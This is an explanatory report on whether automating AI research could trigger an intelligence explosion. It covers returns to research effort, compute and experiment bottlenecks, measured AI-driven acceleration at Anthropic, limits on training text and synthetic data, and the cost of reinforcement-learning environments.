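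Existing chips could run a very large number of automated researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's models. Even the low end of that range, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading developers employ.

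### When the loop speeds up

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and software efficiency doubles in the first six months. The chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. At r = 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work, so the researchers finish it in about 0.7 times as long, or 4.2 months. At r = 0.5, it takes four times as much work, so they need twice as long, or 12 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

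| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Total, for a 16-fold gain | 15 months | 24 months | 90 months |

Under the formula, software would become infinitely efficient after about 20 months if r stayed at 2. That can't happen, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

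The table also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A more general version is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software efficiency and E is current research effort. The parameter β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ sets how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. In these terms, r = λ/β.

### What past progress suggests about r

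*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the language-model estimate is clearly above 1, at 1.89 with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

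Chan and colleagues average these results to show how fast progress could become. With these averages, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. But the averages include a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Growth models usually assume that extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

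The underlying data are rough. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. They measured progress by the computing power needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the computing power needed to run a model. They also left out most improvements that developers make after the main training run, so the true r could be higher than their estimate.

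A more serious problem is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period. Some algorithms are useful only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in large runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the initial stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If part of past progress depended on growth in computing power, r would be lower once that growth stopped.

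Other estimates are closer to 1. One, for computer chess, is 0.83. Tadepalli got his figure of 1.07 by comparing how fast AI software becomes more efficient, about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast AI companies add staff, about 2.4-fold. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and his conclusion depends heavily on which is right. Runaway progress never occurs in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

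To estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks from people, Tadepalli uses the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to better software. He also estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He therefore considers efficiency a tighter limit than capability.

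### Why experiments need computing power

Researchers usually test a new training method by comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so they repeat the test at larger sizes. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that improve AI most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. A million automated researchers could propose a million new methods in a day, but they might have enough chips to test only a few.

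AIs that do research also need chips to run on, and those chips may have to be diverted from experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AIs internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI must have thought the extra AI labour was worth the chips, but diverting more chips to run AIs leaves fewer for testing what they produce.

Computing power was the limit researchers mentioned most often in Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some researchers saw the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that companies could solve by expanding, while others thought physical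 limits might prevent explosive growth. The interviews did not measure how much a shortage would slow their work. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and AI has since become much better at research.

Chan and colleagues argue that labour must matter a great deal too, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer researchers. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many researchers would speed it up as much. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in the production function and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is two thirds. Cutting labour tenfold then makes research 4.3 times slower, but increasing it tenfold makes research only 2.3 times faster.

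Small differences in σ have large effects. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that with σ at about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With the equal weights above, progress could be at most 4 times as fast at a σ of 0.67, and 1.3 times as fast at 0.3. So progress could become much faster for a while even when computing power limits research. It would slow again as improvements became harder to find.

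### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how AI companies have combined staff and computing power. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep costs down will use more of it per employee, and σ determines how much more.

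In the baseline model, research uses labour and raw computing power, counted in FLOP. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 2.58, which means that each time the price of a FLOP halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee. Labour and computing power would then be good substitutes, and AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

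In their alternative model, research needs labour and "frontier experiments", whose size grows with the company's largest training runs. The number of experiments a company can run is its research computing power divided by the computing power used in one of those training runs. The estimate of σ under this model is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

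The models disagree because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If a FLOP becomes half as expensive but the largest training runs grow tenfold, a frontier experiment costs five times as much. In the period Whitfill and Wu studied, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. If they needed FLOP, they were buying more as the price fell and using it in place of labour. If they needed frontier experiments, they were spending more on them as the price rose because labour couldn't replace them.

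When the supply of chips is fixed, r above 1 is enough for an explosion if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. With a share of one half, r would have to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, computing power eventually limits research, and progress can accelerate without end only if improvements get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

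Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. They point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed a great deal. This counts against the baseline model, but less than it appears to, because they had no yearly figures for research computing power. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. Their figures for research computing power were therefore calculated from training compute, the same quantity they later allowed for.

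The fixed ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. The σ near zero could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time, though a different but constant ratio would do no harm. There is reason to doubt the ratio itself, since Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, some wages come from job advertisements, and there are fewer than 30 observations in all.

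Some historical evidence supports the baseline model. A commenter on Davidson's article argued that the ratio of computing power to labour has changed by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a severe bottleneck. Davidson found this a convincing objection to the idea that raw computing power is a strong bottleneck. He thought the objection was weaker if research depends on the number of frontier experiments, which has changed less.

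To settle the matter, researchers need evidence on whether useful experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Varying AI labour instead of human staff would make this test cheaper. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also publish how much computing power they have used for experiments each year, so that researchers wouldn't have to assume a fixed ratio.

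### Getting more from each experiment

AI researchers might need less computing power if they learned more from small experiments. Developers already use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run 1,000 of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized test. But as Whitfill and Wu note, a fixed reduction in size doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To escape the bottleneck for good, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments. Josephson's results suggest that this would be hardest for the most valuable improvements.

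AI could also choose experiments better. In Anthropic's comparisons of AI and human research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models it released in 2025. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 15 researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad ones. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect judgement would produce ten times as many improvements from the same chips, but a company could make that gain only once.

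More efficient code would let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep doing so. In the frontier-experiments model, however, greater efficiency doesn't help. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the old size, but its largest training runs also become twice as big in effective compute, so it can still run only the same number of frontier experiments. More efficient code therefore helps only if researchers can still learn something useful from experiments of the old size.

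Some of these gains also have low limits. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of training much faster than others, which would produce a burst of progress that ends when the remaining parts make up most of the cost of training.

Even so, the gains could multiply. As a hypothetical example, if experiments were a tenth of the size, chosen three times as well and run with code twice as fast, the same chips would give 60 times as many useful results. A one-time gain of that size could have a large effect on a takeoff lasting a few years, even if it couldn't keep progress accelerating forever.

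### The time a training run takes

Training runs can cause delays even when a company has plenty of chips, because the largest now take three months or more. If each generation of AI has to finish training before it can help build the next, there can be at most four generations a year.

Three-month training runs conflict with the fastest forecasts. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of software efficiency takes 2.6 months, less than one run takes, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Developers could keep up that pace only if they made larger improvements in each generation or didn't need a new run for every improvement.

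Instead of starting a long training run, developers can give an existing model further training, connect it to better tools or make it cheaper to run. More efficient algorithms can also shorten a run, since they reach the same ability with less computing power. But a developer that uses the whole gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far any of these methods can go.

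### Automation inside AI companies

Anthropic estimates that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. To make this estimate, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated each one.

If AI did this 26% of the work instantly and the staff moved to the rest, the same amount of work would get done about 1.35 times as fast. The effect on AI progress could be smaller, because the staff might still have to wait for experiments, or larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that AI also changes which work people choose to do. If Claude runs thousands of minor tests that nobody would have bothered with before, its share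 of the work can rise without much effect on progress.

Measures of output are hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff now add about eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, but the extra code could be worth much less than the earlier code.

Estimates of how productivity affects overall progress vary even more. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if research staff worked about five times as fast. The AI Futures Project's model implies that they would have to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take productivity gains about ten times larger than those it had observed, or roughly 40-fold if staff really were four times as productive. A higher figure makes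 more sense if computing power, rather than labour, is the main limit on progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also use the fourfold figure to estimate that research productivity rises by about 9% for each point on an index of AI capabilities. They spread the gain over the 16 points by which Claude had improved. They think staff probably overstated the gain, which would make the true figure lower.

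In November 2026, after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and unreleased models, METR published an estimate that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

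The acceleration may not extend to everything AI does. The index mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but more slowly at the broader tasks that matter to the economy. In that case, AI research could speed up well before AI's economic impact did.

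METR's result shows that AI research can become much faster before AI can do all of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing quickly, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

METR also looked for limits on further progress, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant limit in the next 12 months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wasn't confident in this conclusion, which had changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company did this partly to avoid giving other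 developers a guide to going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

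## The supply of text and other human-made training data

A language model first learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, a stage called pretraining. More computing power lets developers train larger models, but larger models need more text, and the supply of human-written text grows far more slowly than the supply of computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold.

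### How much text a training run needs

Researchers judge pretraining by the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for it, now known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the loss that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Enlarging the model does not reduce the third term, so a developer has to increase both the size of the model and the amount of text.

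Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is 6ND. For a given C, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives

D = √(20C/6)

xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. If all of that compute went to pretraining, the rule would require 41 trillion tokens and a model with 2 trillion parameters. A run 100 times larger would need only ten times as much text, or 410 trillion tokens, because the number of tokens required grows with the square root of compute.

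Growth of that size is plausible during a takeoff. Better algorithms might account for a factor of 100 in the 10,000-fold increase in Davidson's central estimate, and more physical compute for the other factor of 100.

In practice developers use more text than the rule prescribes. A small model trained for longer can match a larger one and is cheaper to run afterwards, so they "overtrain" it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. The model uses 35 billion of its parameters for each token, so it was trained on about 865 tokens per active parameter. The best ratio also depends on the type of model. Microsoft AI puts it at roughly 100 to 200 for sparse models like this one, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time.

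| Tokens per parameter | Text for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Text for a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the original Chinchilla rule | 41 trillion tokens | 410 trillion |
| 100, the low end for Microsoft's sparse models | 91 trillion | 910 trillion |
| 865, as in MAI-Thinking-1 | 270 trillion | 2,700 trillion |

Some of this demand is optional. A developer that ran short of text could stop overtraining and build larger models, which would be more expensive to run but no less capable.

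### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the standard estimate of the amount of text on the public web in *Will we run out of data?*, revised in 2024. They used Google's index as a measure of the public web and put it at about 250 billion pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which gives some 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

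Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people have written 3,100 trillion tokens online, including private messages and text on closed platforms, which sets an upper limit on the supply.

*Will we run out of data?* assumes that developers could use only 10 to 40% of web text, once they had removed duplicates, without losing much performance. But a model can read good text more than once, which the paper counts as multiplying the stock by up to five. These adjustments roughly cancel out. The paper's 2024 summary puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and the paper projects about 400 trillion by the time models use all of it. The larger figure is almost exactly what the Chinchilla rule requires for a run 100 times larger than Grok 4's.

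If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would become 100 times larger in just under three years. A new source of text that doubled the effective stock would allow a run four times as large, which is about ten months of growth at that rate.

### What happened to the forecasts

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Two years later they forecast that public text as a whole would run out between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if developers overtrained their largest models fivefold. Fortune (2024) attributed the change partly to new techniques for using existing data better, including training on the same text several times. Researchers had also found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than collections of books and other curated sources.

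Some people thought AI developers had already reached the limit of human-made data. Elon Musk said in early 2025 that AI training had used up human knowledge in 2024, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "peak data", a view that OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes.

As of 2026, there is no sign of a general stop. Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens are about a tenth of the estimated effective stock, and the company used no AI-written text in pretraining. Published datasets have also grown more slowly than Villalobos and colleagues projected. They assumed that the largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and would grow 2.4 times a year, which would give 58 trillion in 2026. But the leading developers don't publish the size of their datasets, so some may be much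 closer to the limit than Microsoft.

Demand for text may have grown slowly because most of the progress at OpenAI, at least, between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and compute. This refutes the claim that pretraining had already reached its limit, but the median date in the revised forecast is still two years away.

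### Getting more out of the same text

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repetition worsens performance. A model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that made one pass over 178 billion.

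They fitted a formula in which U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of extra passes, and each pass is worth less than the one before:

effective text = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Training on the same text four times is as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much text, and 16 passes are as useful as 10.5 times as much. The benefit never exceeds that of 16 times as much text, regardless of the number of passes. Mixing Python code into the training text helped as much as doubling the text, even on tests that involved no programming.

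This formula is too generous, because it never allows repetition to do harm. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of smaller models and found that too many passes raise the loss. The model starts to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. Each extra pass does more damage than the last, and larger models suffer sooner. In the simplest version of their law, repetition adds a penalty to the loss of

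P × R × N/U

where P is a constant. In one test they had 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget. The 2023 formula recommended a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained both, and theirs predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3 (lower is better).

Developers can also make memorising harder. Weight decay, a standard technique, pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training unless larger values fit the data much better. Lovelace and colleagues cut the repetition penalty by about 70% by making weight decay ten times stronger than usual.

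Kim and colleagues asked how far this could go if a developer had unlimited computing power but a fixed amount of text, which they set at 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, their models eventually got worse as they added passes or parameters. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger, larger models kept getting better. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, both changes together would match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

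If a fivefold gain held at full scale, developers would run out of text about two years later. Villalobos and colleagues already counted some gain from repetition in their estimate of the stock of text, so the full fivefold gain can't be added on top of it. Microsoft's dataset is also 150,000 times larger than the one in this experiment. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more text, but they are extrapolating. Achieving the full gain also takes far more computing power than any developer could spare during a chip shortage.

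Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words in any order, might tolerate repeated data better than ordinary language models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that they can outperform ordinary models when both train repeatedly on the same text.

### Better text and rewritten text

Choosing training text well can substitute for a large amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of them. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth as much as 12 times more compute, while moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 one was worth 3.7 times more.

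Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, 50 million times less than Grok 4. Patel and Han suspect that the advantage of clean data shrinks in large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also uses up the stock faster. If a developer keeps only the best tenth of its text, it needs ten passes over that text to get the same number of tokens, and the repetition does damage.

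AI could speed up this work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, points out that automated researchers could run experiments to find better selections of text. But better selection would not increase the amount of text on the web.

Developers can add to the supply of training text by having a language model rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers, then training on both versions. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured what share of the training text should be rewrites, counting the compute needed to produce them. For general web text, the best share rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% at 10^22 FLOP.

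On 10 of 16 collections of text, the resulting model, with 22 billion parameters, predicted text better than the model that had written its rewrites, despite using a tenth of the compute. So a weaker model can help to train a stronger one. However, part of the benefit came from the rewriting model's own training data, which included much better code than the web pages did. A third of the total improvement was on a collection of programming languages.

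A second experiment removed most of that advantage. Roberts and colleagues started with only 5 billion tokens, trained a rewriting model on those same tokens, and gave it 1,000 examples of rewriting by a stronger AI. Models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters still did better when trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites than on any number of passes over the originals alone. Rewriting helped more as the compute used on the same text increased, and for the largest model the best share of rewrites in the mixture rose from 13% to 71%.

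If the rewriting model is as large as the one in training, producing a rewritten token takes two thirds as much compute as training on it. A training run in which half the tokens were rewrites would therefore take a third more compute than one on natural text alone, which is less than three months of growth in training compute at the current pace. Roberts and colleagues also found that rewriting helped less when they started with a better dataset, so the leading developers may gain less from it.

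### Images, video and private text

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The number of tokens they provide depends on how a model encodes them. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they add about 400 trillion tokens, not far from the stock of text. Some models use 1,024 tokens for one image, but they don't necessarily learn 50 times as much from it. Sound recordings would add perhaps 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

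This material is valuable for teaching AI to use a screen or understand speech, but it is much less clear whether it makes a model better at law or mathematics. Epoch AI mentions one experiment in which training on speech and text together gave better results than training on either alone, but says that research on transfer between types of data is scarce. Transcribing speech is a more reliable way to get useful training data from recordings.

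Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of it would postpone the exhaustion of the supply of training text by about a year and a half. They doubt that anyone will do so, because it would seriously violate privacy, the average quality is probably low, and the data belong to several competing companies.

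Paying people to write training text on this scale is impractical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Text written by AI

Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could generate 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, the chips would produce as much text as the effective stock of human text in little over a month. It is harder to produce text from which a model can learn something it couldn't already have written.

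Models can generate useful training data when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A developer can have a model write a thousand programs, run them, and train on those that work. In mathematics, it can discard proofs that contain errors. A model can also write better answers than usual by reasoning at length, and its successor can learn to give them directly. Epoch AI estimated that generating a full training set in this way would take about as much compute as the training itself. It considered it plausible but unproven that the method would work for text in general. If it did, doubling the compute needed for a run would set developers back by about five months.

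Synthetic text can already be used to train capable small models. *Generating persistent, editable 3D worlds* reports that the AI company Pleias trained a model with 321 million parameters on fewer than 200 billion tokens of synthetic text, all of it traceable to Wikipedia, and got the best results in its size class on major tests. This is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger, which have to learn far more than Wikipedia contains.

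A common worry is model collapse, in which models that train on the output of earlier models become steadily worse. Information about rare things disappears first. Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a certain plant, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the plant. If that happens and the next model trains only on those documents, neither it nor any model later in the chain can learn that the plant exists. Errors also build up, because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model when synthetic data replace all real data in every generation, but finds that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome.

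*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares three ways of handling training data in a model simple enough to solve exactly. If each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, reaching 100 times its first value after 100 generations. If the amount of synthetic data grows with each generation but the real data are still discarded, the error reaches only about five times its first value after 100 generations, though it never stops growing. If developers keep the real data and add each generation's output to it, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Experiments followed the same pattern.

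The last case is closest to what developers do. They can keep old web archives when new AI text appears, and they can filter what they add. Microsoft AI tried to remove AI-written pages from its data, and Roberts and colleagues used only pages collected before 2023.

Researchers still disagree about the danger of model collapse, partly because they define it differently. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* it means that errors grow without limit. Others use it for any lasting loss of quality compared with real data, and some of them argue that even a small fixed share of synthetic text is harmful. *Position* (2025) objects that this confuses a sufficient condition with a necessary one. Keeping a fixed share of real data prevents runaway errors, but errors also stay bounded when the real share shrinks towards zero. Even a bounded loss could matter to a developer, because it might make synthetic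 text worth much less per token than human text.

### Copyright and blocked crawlers

Somebody owns the copyright to most public text. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that its library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. In the same week as the first ruling, another judge ruled in Meta's favour but warned that authors with better evidence of lost sales could win such cases. Neither ruling binds other courts.

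The largest developers can afford these sums. Anthropic's settlement equals about two weeks of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Developers can also buy permission, and by 2024 OpenAI had agreements with Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *TIME* and Vox Media. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text available, since individual writers can rarely prove that a developer used their work or afford to sue. It expected a larger effect on books and good journalism, which are scarcer and more useful per token.

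Website owners can also use a robots.txt file to ask AI companies' crawlers not to collect their text, which only some crawlers obey, or block the crawlers outright. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Blocking mainly reduces the supply of new text, because developers keep the archives they already hold. New text adds only a few per cent a year to the stock, so blocking affects a model's knowledge of recent events more than its general ability.

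There is little direct evidence on whether any of this has slowed a leading developer. Microsoft used only public and licensed human text, and its model is competitive with others of similar size, which suggests that the effect is small. New companies may find the costs harder to bear, but they don't determine how fast the most advanced models improve. A ruling that forced developers to discard existing models or datasets would be far more disruptive than any settlement so far.

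### Shortages in particular fields

Text can be plentiful overall and still very scarce in one language or subject. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and that China's government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same percentage applies to tokens, the public web has under 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering. For Basque or Slovenian, one large filtered collection has only around 100 million tokens, which by the Chinchilla rule is enough to train a model with about 5 million parameters.

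But models don't have to learn each language or subject separately. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites evidence that when text in one language is scarce, good text in another can partly make up for the shortage. A model that has learned chemistry in English needs far less Chinese text to discuss it in Chinese.

Methods that use more compute to save data are also much more practical for small collections. Kim and colleagues gave an existing model further training in mathematics. Training repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and using a group of models gave better results than a standard single pass over all 73 billion tokens.

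None of these methods helps much when nobody has written the knowledge down. A maintenance crew may know from the sound of a pump which part is failing, and a firm's staff may know which of its rules everyone ignores. Web pages contain little of this knowledge, and a model that rewrites them can add only what it learned in training. A shortage of such knowledge would delay the use of AI in particular jobs, unless AI could learn those jobs by trial and error, but it wouldn't reduce AI's general abilities.

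## Training environments and feedback from the real world

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and finds out which ones worked, so it can learn to do things that nobody has explained in writing. By 2026 this made up a large part of AI training. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that it accounted for more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a data supplier, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Pretraining could draw on the whole web, but no comparable stock of scored tasks exists, so developers have to create most of them.

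### One task from start to finish

In a training environment, a model gets a task and a set of actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. A scorer marks the result, and training adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

Suppose a calendar program showed meetings an hour late after the clocks changed, and years ago a programmer fixed the bug and added a test that checks the times. To turn this fix into a training task, a builder restores the faulty version and installs it in a container, a sealed-off space with all the software the program needs. At least one test must fail on the faulty version and pass on the fixed one, and the fix must not break any other test. Few old fixes qualify. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public collection that started with 450,000 proposed program changes and ended with 21,336 tasks, about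 5%.

The model receives the user's report but not the repair. It reads files, edits code and runs commands until it ends the attempt. The scorer then runs the tests and gives the attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If 4 of 64 attempts pass, the average score is about 0.06, so each success is about 0.94 above average and each failure about 0.06 below. In the simplest method, training makes the choices in each successful attempt more likely in proportion to that difference, and the choices in each failed attempt slightly less likely. The developer repeats this with thousands of other tasks.

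If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 64 pass.

### Why good environments are expensive

Tasks therefore have to suit the model's current ability. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments, and several of them wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of its attempts. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success if the model's success rate is 2%, but only a 6% chance if the rate is 0.1%. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might discard it, so developers need new tasks as models improve.

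A training environment also has to behave like the software it imitates. Developers copy websites and office programs so that a model can practise without ordering real goods or deleting real files. One researcher complained that many of these copies are too buggy to be useful.

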